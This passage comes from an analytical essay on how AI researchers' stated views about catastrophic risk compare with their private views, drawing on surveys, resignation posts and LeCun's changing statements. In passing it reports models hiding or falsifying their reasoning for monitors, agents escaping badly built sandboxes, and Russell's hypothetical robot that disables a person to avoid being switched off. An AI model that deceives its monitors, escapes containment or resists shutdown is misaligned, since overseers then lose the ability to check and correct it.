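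The 3.4% also partly reflects how the team drew its categories. Four others covered related worries: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." The five categories add up to 12%, which would put them above malicious use. That total is a maximum, because the team could give one answer up to three labels, and some of these answers may have concerned milder problems. The true share for worries about advanced AI and its control is between 4% and 12%.

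That is still a minority, and the UCL survey is better evidence than the AI Impacts one about what comes to researchers' minds first. Nobody had prompted them to think about extinction. Other answers were calm as well: 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% that the risks are greater. But 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, which fits poorly with the idea that researchers see AI as just another technology. (The team left AGI undefined, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.)

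O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for obscuring their uncertainty with a number. They also note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. The criticism about false precision has some merit, because researchers gave inconsistent answers about extinction. But nobody can learn how likely researchers think a catastrophe is without asking them. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their survey can't support that advice by itself, because it doesn't estimate how large the future risks are.

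They also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues that sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 0.2% were indifferent. Many researchers who sound hedged may therefore simply be reporting mixed feelings.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts kept the same wording across its three surveys, so they are the best evidence on whether concern has grown. The answer depends on the survey question.

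| AI Impacts respondents | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave an extremely bad outcome 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The drop from 48% to 38% is weak evidence that concern fell after the release of ChatGPT, and the increase from 49% to 70% is weak evidence that it rose, even though both changes are too large to be sampling error.

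The drop appears only in the general question. On the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the medians did not change and the means changed by about a point. Respondents in 2023 also gave slightly less weight to extremely *good* outcomes, so they may have become warier of extremes in general. Respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample, so the wider invitation list doesn't explain the change.

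Nearly all of the increase in support for safety research came before ChatGPT. The 2022 survey closed in August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The question asked how much priority safety research should have relative to what it had at the time. If the field gave this research more attention in 2023 than in 2016, the 70% who wanted more in 2023 were asking for an increase from a higher level, and the table understates the shift.

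Opinions can also shift while the median stays the same. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until enough people move past it, and then jumps. Grace and Sandkühler's paper cites a 2019 survey by another team of authors at the same two conferences. Of 2,652 people, 524 took part, and their median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. Concern may have fallen and recovered between 2016 and 2022, or the other team may have reached slightly different people.

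Answers to the question about safety research also put a rough upper limit on how common hedged dismissals can be. Someone who thinks nothing needs to be done differently should not want more safety research, and only 30% of respondents in 2023 did not want more, down from 51% in 2016. That 30% includes people who dismiss the risk flatly and people who think the existing effort is about right. The limit isn't strict, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include making ordinary systems more reliable, and a researcher could want that while thinking extinction absurd. Still, the conclusion that nothing needs to be done differently was a minority view among these researchers in 2023, even though the claims behind it were common.

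Hedged views partly reflected a belief that other people worry for bad reasons. In 2023, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, at least one researcher in eight held both views. The two are compatible, because people can worry about a real risk for mistaken reasons, but holding both makes it easy to tell a worried audience to calm down.

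### Since 2023

The latest point in the AI Impacts series appears to be October 2023, so the series lacks the more recent results that would be most useful. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, posted to an online forum in July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys with a similar result. Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by December 2026.

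Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure is hard to compare with the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed, and 38% faster progress.

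Support for slowing down may well have risen in three years, but the two figures, 35% and more than half, aren't directly comparable. The 2023 question was about the pace of AI in general and what would make people hopeful, whereas the new figure concerns the most advanced systems and includes people who want to stop. A headline percentage also doesn't show who was sampled, how many declined to answer or what other options were offered. Any of these could account for a difference of fifteen or twenty points. In Field's survey, for example, safety researchers averaged 1.6 out of 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while people in industry averaged 3.6. Inviting more of one group than the other would give a very different result from the same field.

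Comparisons between the other surveys are no more reliable. The 42% of Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about can't be compared with the quarter of Etzioni's respondents in 2016 who thought superintelligence would never come, because the questions, definitions and people were all different. The UCL figure of 3.4% has no earlier counterpart, so it can't show whether fear of extinction is growing or declining. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by company employees from section 3, can't show this either, because a petition doesn't record how many people were asked to sign or how many disagreed.

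Only comparisons within the AI Impacts series are therefore sound, and they end before most of the progress described in section 4. In 2023, its respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI started resolving famous open problems in large numbers about three years later. The 5% median thus comes from people who expected AI to advance much more slowly than it has, and finding out what they think now would require a new survey with the old wording.

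## Why researchers may sound calmer in public than in private

Researchers may describe AI risk more mildly to newspapers than in surveys. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends, but that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He added that he had heard the same people express fear in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his post.

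If he is right, some researchers who make hedged dismissals mean the concession but not the minimising claim, which they add for their audience.

### September 2026

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, but didn't call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who could see the hazards kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

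Colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half, judging by the post times in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang, who had moved to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, said the worry was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

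*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he didn't know his probability for literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

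The posts are good evidence that serious worry is common among some groups of staff at these companies. They are weaker evidence for Coxon's more specific claim, that senior people tone down their worry for the press. He named nobody and didn't compare any public statement with a private one. Hubinger and Turner both replied to the post containing the claim and said he was right, but each then confirmed the worry without mentioning the press.

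Zeteo asked the people who had come forward why they had taken so long. Part of the answer is that people in the industry had already spoken publicly. Two months earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, along with some of their bosses, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Geoffrey Hinton had for years put the risk at 10% or more. Much of the worry was therefore already public by September.

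Reporters can also soften researchers' warnings. VandeHei and Allen quote Coxon on the end of the decade and Marks on "the next few years", then tell readers that nobody is warning of "an imminent high-level threat". They may have meant that today's models aren't the danger, which is roughly what Coxon told CNN. But a reader who remembered only the reassurance would think the researchers were much calmer than they were.

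### Stuart Russell's colleagues

Stuart Russell had described something similar a decade earlier, and like Coxon, he gave no names. In a remark Slate Star Codex quoted in 2015, he said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 gives him some support, since about half of its respondents wanted more priority for safety research. Press coverage had suggested much less concern. A *Popular Science* article, for example, said that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Scott Alexander complained that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics. If reporters choose calm researchers to quote, a field can look calmer than it is even when everyone quoted is candid.

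Russell also gave a different account of his colleagues that spring. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), when asked what worried him about human-level AI, he recalled that his 1994 textbook had a section called "What if we do succeed?" He wrote it because people in AI weren't thinking about the question much. "Probably it was just too far away," he said. On this account, his colleagues weren't hiding a fear, because they had hardly considered the danger. Both accounts can be true, since this one describes the field in the early 1990s and the other describes some of its senior members twenty years later.

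### Burned by hype

Researchers might also play down AI risk because of the "AI winters", periods in the 1970s and late 1980s when funders cut their support for AI after it failed to deliver what enthusiasts had predicted. Someone who lived through one might avoid suggesting that machines will soon match people, and it is hard to warn about superintelligence without suggesting that.

Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction* that by 2012, after several rounds of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. They worked instead on specific tasks such as driving. David McAllester, the dissenter on the 2009 panel, similarly wrote on his blog that most computer science academics "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Both were describing colleagues from experience, and both were worried about AI themselves.

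If researchers tone down their warnings to prevent a collapse in funding and jobs, they should still fear one. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that produced today's language models. They defined an "NLP winter" as a fall of at least half in funding and jobs from their peak. Of the respondents, 30% expected one within ten years and 62% within thirty. These answers don't show that anybody tones down their warnings to prevent a winter, though.

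If fear of another AI winter kept researchers calm, veterans should also be calmer than newcomers because they remember the funding cuts, but seniority made little difference to the answers in the AI Impacts survey. A third prediction is that people who fear hype will be as shy about AI's benefits as about its dangers. That may have been true at an academic conference in 2005, but it isn't true of the AI companies of 2026, whose leaders have long forecast that their technology will surpass human intellect in almost every field. Fear of another winter therefore probably explains some of the culture that Krueger and McAllester met, but rather little of what company researchers now tell the press.

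### Real science and science fiction

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the way scientists mark off real science from what they regard as outside it. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall changed his description of science to suit his rival, though each version had some truth in it. He stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he was competing with the clergy, and that it was theoretical and pure when he was competing with engineers.

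Boundary-work predicts that researchers will answer a warning by discussing who gave it. Krueger says that when worries about AI resurfaced outside the field, researchers were too quick to dismiss the outsiders as ignorant and the worries as science fiction. He adds that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system will kill everyone, which makes the subject easy to place outside science. The *Popular Science* article drew the same boundary on researchers' behalf by defining genuine researchers as "people who grapple with making systems that work at all".

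This kind of boundary can also move when someone crosses it. Alexander recalled that around 2007 people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking voiced concern, he heard that no real experts in the field believed in it. This looks like Tyndall's shifting boundary, but the evidence is the memory of one man who was himself worried about AI risk, and the two objections may have come from different people.

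Researchers commonly believe that public worry comes from misunderstanding AI research (see section 7). This belief fits boundary-work, but it also fits the simpler explanation that many public fears about AI are misunderstandings. A researcher who answers a question about robots turning evil by calling it science fiction may be both drawing a boundary around her profession and correcting a mistake.

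People who worry about AI do boundary-work too. When Krueger says that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for AI risk, he treats them as the outsiders. VandeHei and Allen call it reckless not to take company staff seriously, because the staff see models the public hasn't seen. That is a reasonable argument for trusting the staff on how capable the next models will be, but a weaker one for trusting them on whether governments would notice a failure in time, because working on a language model doesn't teach people how governments behave.

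### What employers want

A company that sells AI to hospitals and banks would like its staff to sound calm. But alarm can also benefit a company, for example by making its product seem enormously powerful (see section 6). An employer's interests can therefore explain any statement after the fact, whether calm or alarmed. It is more useful to ask what a particular speaker stood to gain.

Coxon had less to gain than most from talking up Anthropic's value. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left the company after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He argued that he therefore had no reason to exaggerate its worth. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of everyone surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would too. That is easy to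 say, and Zeteo questioned whether he would do it once the company's shares went on sale. Still, the simplest reading is that both men meant what they said, though sincere people can be wrong.

If employers were suppressing alarm, people should become more outspoken when they leave. Coxon and Turner fit this prediction, but Hubinger, Marks, Wang and Thomas all posted while still employed. They may have felt safe because of where they worked. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. An employee who puts the chance of extinction above 10% isn't contradicting him. Someone who posted the same estimate at a company whose leaders call the risk remote could lose a promotion, so we can't infer from the openness of Anthropic's staff how freely people speak elsewhere.

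According to paddo, Amodei also published a plan to keep building, so a company can state the danger openly and still carry on. Stanciuc describes a trap in which everyone seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone without handing the lead to whoever worries least. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports Coxon's account that Anthropic was racing because it thought it was the only responsible company. People in that position don't need a hedged dismissal, because they already have another reason to go ahead.

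### Erring towards less drama

Scientists may also understate dramatic findings out of professional habit. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had done this, and called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Brysse and her colleagues found that assessments had underestimated several effects of warming, even though critics often accused the scientists of exaggerating. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 projections of sea-level rise, for instance, left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because nobody could yet model them well. Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one, and a dramatic claim can make the scientist who makes it look less objective.

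This most closely matches what Coxon described, since people who hedge "to sound sensible" are protecting a reputation for restraint. Andrew Davison's worry in section 2 that he was going out on a limb in scientific circles is another sign of this concern for reputation.

If AI researchers also hold back, their forecasts should be too low. Experts did underestimate the pace of progress in the tournament described in section 5. But they were answering on a forecasting platform, not talking to a reporter, so they probably expected slower progress and weren't holding back.

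The comparison with climate science also fails for estimates of the risk itself. Brysse and her colleagues could compare old climate projections with later measurements. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, so there is no record of whether researchers' estimates have been too low, about right or too high.

### Pluralistic ignorance

These pressures on individuals can produce what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which many people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do.

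In the best-known study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. Students rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves. They can't nearly all have been less comfortable than average, so many must have misjudged their peers. They knew about their own doubts but saw other students only at parties, where everybody seemed to be enjoying themselves. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, though the women's did not.

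Krueger describes a similar inference from before he worked in AI. He knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and it seemed an obvious threat, but he "figured researchers must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years among them, he decided that their main reasons were cultural and historical. If many researchers reasoned as he first did, each would have taken the others' silence for a considered judgement and reassured others by staying silent too.

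This can explain public calm about AI only if many researchers are privately worried and underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried too.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues thought

The survey by Michael and colleagues, cited in Section 7 for its result on catastrophe, asked respondents for their own views. After each group of questions, respondents also guessed what share of the field would agree with each statement, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged these guesses using the midpoint of each band.

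| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
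| NLP research will be good for the world in future | 87% | 71% |

Respondents knew that worry about catastrophe was a minority view, and their average guess at the size of that minority was almost exactly right. Prentice and Miller, by contrast, found that students misjudged their peers' views on drinking. The survey could detect such mistakes, since respondents badly misjudged one another on other subjects, most of all on scaling.

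Respondents underestimated how many colleagues expected revolutionary change in society, which fits the idea that researchers play down big claims. But they also underestimated how many thought their field was good for the world. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate, which would mean that language researchers in 2022 were more optimistic in private than they sounded in public.

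The result on catastrophe isn't conclusive, because an average guess can be accurate even when the individual guesses are wrong. If 55% of respondents had chosen the 0–20% band and 45% the 60–80% band, the average guess would also be 37%, though nobody would have chosen the correct band. The researchers also note that uncertain people tend to guess near the middle. This pulls the average towards 50% and could have hidden a tendency to underestimate how many colleagues were worried. Some respondents disagreed with the statement only because they thought nuclear war was too strong a comparison, so 36% may understate how many were seriously concerned.

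The survey overrepresented Americans and probably Twitter users. It ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, and in the published version Michael and colleagues wondered how opinions had shifted since. It doesn't show what staff at OpenAI or Anthropic believe about each other today.

The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their guesses about colleagues made the largest errors on average, and those who were slightly confident made the smallest. This is a small finding, but it is a reason to be more careful with claims about what "most researchers think".

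The posts of September 2026 are also evidence against pluralistic ignorance at the companies. Wang wrote that the worry was common among her peers, and Marks could say how it varied with seniority, so they knew what their colleagues thought. The many replies to one resignation could suggest otherwise, because people who wrongly think they are alone often speak up once somebody else has. If the public didn't know what staff thought, the reason was more likely what staff chose to say publicly or what outsiders chose to believe.

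### What people say without their names

Researchers may speak more openly about their private views when they are promised anonymity. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, was based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers had found no technical means of controlling the most advanced models, which sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

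This is alarming, but it is similar to what Hubinger had posted under his own name in September. By November, the gap between what these employees said in private and in public seems to have been fairly small.

The sources did disagree with Coxon's picture of their bosses. He had described senior people who were frightened in private, and Marks had said that concern rose with seniority. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared they would choose profit over safety. Perhaps Marks had senior researchers in mind and the others meant management. Or perhaps the executives are frightened and release the models anyway, which would look much the same from below as being out of touch. (OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't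 make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly.)

Two dozen sources can't show what share of staff agree with them, especially since worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. Surveys are better for that, and they can directly test whether Coxon's claim explains the calm across the whole field. If researchers were calm only in public, they should sound much more alarmed when they answer anonymously.

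The researchers surveyed in 2023 and 2024 (see section 7) sounded somewhat more alarmed than the best-known sceptics but far calmer than Coxon's colleagues. In 2023, most respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment within the next hundred years below 10%. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction alone within ten years above 10%.

Most researchers who sounded calm in those years probably were fairly calm. Social pressure may have moved some of them from "this worries me" to "this is unlikely", but it can't account for most of the difference between them and Hubinger. Even the survey answers may not be wholly private. Michael and colleagues think the answers to their survey lie somewhere between belief and signalling, because respondents may tick a box to side with a camp.

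Coxon's claim could still be true of the people he was talking about. Senior staff at a few companies are a tiny part of the field the surveys cover, and the AI Impacts figures are three years old. Those staff have also seen things that other researchers haven't. For instance, an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented. If insiders are more alarmed than professors, the reason may be what they have seen rather than anyone hiding their views. Comparing an anonymous survey of senior company staff with what the same group tells the press would distinguish between these explanations.

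### A cause is not a refutation

Like a warning (see section 6), a reassurance can be true whatever the speaker's motive. A professor's fear of looking foolish in front of her colleagues might lead her to say the risk is small, and she could still be right. Her motive matters only to people who rely on her word.

Social pressure affects how much weight to give a view because many people hold it. Ten professors who each looked into AI risk and came away calm are ten pieces of evidence, but they are closer to one if only one looked into it and the rest took their cue from him. Before he joined the field, Krueger was treating people who had taken their cue from others as if each had looked into the risk independently.

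Ten people on one corridor may also seem more worried than they are. At a company where the senior staff are the most concerned, a new recruit who puts the risk at one in a thousand has her own reasons to speak carefully. She might nod along, and her colleagues might count her as sharing their fear. Wang would then have found the worry common among her peers whether or not all of them felt it. In the forecasting tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts were, which hints at the same effect. Nobody seems to have asked the staff of an AI company to guess one another's answers, as the language researchers were asked to do in 2022.

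## How a hedge outlasts the argument beneath it

In 2007 people told Scott Alexander that only cranks believed in AI risk. By 2015, after Stephen Hawking and others had spoken up, they told him that no real experts did (section 8). He answered on Slate Star Codex with a list of eminent AI researchers who took the danger seriously, and a reader raised a third objection. The reader suggested that people who expect superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. On this argument, it proves little that some AI researchers believe in it.

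Alexander thought he could accept either of the last two objections, but not both from the same person. Someone who distrusts outsiders for their ignorance and insiders for their bias has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another reader replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That's possible, but then the sceptical experts' testimony deserves no more trust than anyone else's, and we can only examine the arguments.

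A conclusion can stay the same while its reasons change in four steps:

1. Somebody gives a reason for not worrying.
2. Events, or a good reply, weaken that reason.
3. Somebody gives a different reason.
4. The advice stays the same.

It matters a great deal whether the same person speaks at steps 1 and 3. Suppose that 60 of Alexander's acquaintances in 2007 dismissed AI risk because only cranks believed in it, and 40 because no AI expert did. When Hawking spoke up, the 60 might have changed their minds. Alexander would then have heard objections only from the 40, and he might have thought the sceptics had swapped one excuse for another, though each had been consistent.

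People still use the objection about real experts. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview from October, a reporter asked Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, whether Jacob Coxon's fears reflected a real concern among young researchers. "Not among researchers," he said. He described the worried staff of AI companies as naive 25-year-olds, many of whom aren't really engineers. His description leaves out Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research at Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But Jordan may never have used any other objection, so his interview isn't evidence that people replace one reason with another. To show that, we need one person's statements over many years.

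### Yann LeCun, 2013 to 2026

Yann LeCun has commented on the subject for thirteen years, mostly while leading AI research at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. In 2013 he worried about hype. Gary Marcus's article *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014) quotes a post in which LeCun wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims about it.

In February 2014, LeCun gave a fuller account of his views in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014). He thought machines would eventually rival human intelligence, but he didn't believe in the singularity, because growth that looks exponential may be the start of an S-shaped curve that flattens. He compared AI research to speeding through fog along what seems to be a highway but is really a car park with a brick wall at the far end. He said deep learning might go through the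 same unbounded optimism and backlash as earlier methods had.

His most cautious statement on the subject came in 2015, when he said that even a very unlikely and distant risk deserves precautions. He wanted guidelines and AI-ethics panels, modelled on the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which predated the wide use of genetic engineering.

By early 2016 LeCun was relying more on engineering. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a Facebook post in which he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and put any risk at least a few decades away. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. LeCun labelled the post as not really serious, but Muehlhauser took the label to cover only a proposal to build a specialised AI that would destroy a rogue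 one. Muehlhauser, a former director of an institute that studies AI risk, agreed about the timing but objected that LeCun was arguing against malevolent machines, which nobody he knew of was worried about.

In April 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported LeCun's view that robots wouldn't take over, "at least, not anytime soon". He also made a rare forecast with a date, quoted by OODA Loop, saying that nobody needed to worry about "some secretive company coming up with a solution in five years".

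LeCun's most detailed defence came in a 2019 online exchange, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody built it to hate people or want to survive. LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals and no safeguards. He argued that designers could build safeguards into its goals and add more if it misbehaved. If those failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine to neutralise it.

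LeCun thought that putting the wrong goal into a very powerful system was too stupid a mistake to happen. Russell thought clever people at Facebook had already made it, since LeCun himself had mentioned that the company stopped trying to maximise clicks some years earlier. LeCun took the change as evidence that people fix such mistakes. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people could still correct the goal if the system were clever enough to resist.

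LeCun also said in that exchange that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for superintelligent machines, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". This fits badly with the rest of his case, because if it is too early to say how one might go wrong, it is also too early to say that controlling it will be easy.

After ChatGPT, LeCun used stronger language. In June 2023 he told the BBC that something was "preposterously ridiculous", but news outlets disagreed about what he meant. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) applied the phrase to the idea of an existential threat, while Verdict applied it to warnings that human-level AI was imminent. Someone could doubt that human-level AI is imminent and still believe that AI poses an existential threat. He also said that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it", which assumes that people would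 realise in time and that every company would then stop. CoinGeek quotes him as calling the debate on existential risk "very premature" and comparing regulation of AI to regulating jet airlines in the 1920s. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that the success of language models had surprised him and others in the field, but he still didn't think making them bigger was the way forward.

On 1 October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed that summer's attack on Hugging Face on poor design and called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, but their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs, which competes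 with the laboratories he was criticising. Eleven days later in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also expected progress to come gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful AI could not suddenly appear.

### What changed and what stayed

Much of LeCun's position has been stable since before ChatGPT. In 2014 he already thought that machines would one day rival people and that growth would meet friction, and since 2016 he has treated control as an ordinary engineering problem.

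His timeline has shortened, from "decades" in 2017 to years or perhaps decades in 2023. He also claims fewer limits on what machines can do. CoinGeek quotes him as saying that language models were "not capable of real reasoning", but in Seoul he made an exception for mathematics and software, which both require a good deal of reasoning. In 2015 he wanted precautions designed ahead of time, but in 2026 he opposed calls to slow development. He still made safety conditional on proper standards, and said that with them, developing AI would be safer than building a jet.

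The table shows how some of his forecasts have turned out.

| Forecast | Made | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars will drive themselves without machines being very smart | 2014 | Correct in the cities where driverless taxis operate |
| Deep learning may go through hype and then a backlash | 2014 | Plenty of hype, but no backlash on the scale of the AI winters |
| No secretive company will have human-level AI within five years | 2017 | Correct |
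| Human-level AI is decades away | 2017 | Undecided until at least 2037 |
| Making language models bigger is not the way forward | After ChatGPT | Undecided, though they have gone much further than he expected |

His forecasting record is respectable, and better than that of the enthusiasts he was answering in 2014. But none of these forecasts is about danger, so we can learn little from them about whether he is right to be calm.

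His argument from engineering has held up less well. In 2016 and 2019 he was reassured by his belief that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without brakes. In 2026 he said that a leading company had let its agents get out of badly designed sandboxes, and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of security. If he is right, some of the people building the most powerful systems are careless in the way he had thought implausible, which should have made him somewhat less confident. Instead, he treated the carelessness as a new reason for calm, arguing that the agents weren't rebelling and that better engineers would have contained them.

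His reply is that today's agents aren't clever enough to threaten humanity, so a leaky sandbox does limited damage and people learn from it to build better ones, just as engineers learned from early jet crashes. This is a good argument as long as people can still fix the next version after each failure, which is what he and Russell disagreed about in 2019.

### Bengio, Hinton and Etzioni

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and for years their views on AI risk were fairly close to his. In the 2019 exchange, Bengio acted as a friendly mediator. He thought it reasonable to expect that people would eventually learn to give machines the right goals, and he said such machines were "not for tomorrow". But he also said it seemed hard to deny completely that a future system might foil attempts to control it, and that it wasn't too early to start thinking about this. He suggested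 that LeCun would be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not.

By 2023 Bengio had signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful systems. He explained that he had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but ChatGPT and its successors had convinced him it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. He also said he had worried so little before partly because it is hard to accept that your life's work may be dangerous, and he probably hadn't wanted to think about it much.

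Hinton gave a similar account when he left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had assumed for years that making neural networks more like brains would make them better. He changed his mind partly because he came to suspect that digital networks already had an advantage over brains, since thousands of copies can each learn something different and share it at once.

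Neither Bengio nor Hinton says that a new argument for the danger changed his mind. Bengio had heard Russell's argument in 2019 and had summarised it accurately for the others. Both men came to think the machines might arrive sooner, which suggests that they had been calm largely because they thought the machines were far off. The same seems true of the members of the 2009 panel who became more concerned when machine perception started to work (section 2). LeCun's calm rests more on the belief that people can control whatever they build, so a nearer date gives him less reason to change his mind. All three could therefore have responded to the same events in ways consistent with their earlier reasoning.

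Changing your mind doesn't prove you're right. Hinton and Bengio may have overreacted to a few surprising years, and journalists pay more attention to a famous scientist who recants than to one whose views stay the same. Hinton and Bengio's explanations also rely on memory, and people don't always remember accurately why they once believed something.

Oren Etzioni, whose 2016 survey appears in section 3, doesn't seem to have changed his view much, at least in the seven years that followed. In June 2023 he told the *New York Times* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk about existential risk. He then founded a non-profit to detect political deepfakes, which suggests he was more worried about present harms.

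Etzioni's case is useful because he wrote down in advance what would alarm him. At least two of his "canaries", or warning signs, have now been at least partly met. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and in 2025 a language model passed a five-minute version of the Turing test. He could fairly object that the taxis work only in mapped areas and that five minutes is a short conversation. But his list lets anyone ask him whether these developments count, which isn't possible with "beyond the foreseeable horizon" because the phrase doesn't specify any events to check.

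### Vael Gates's interviews

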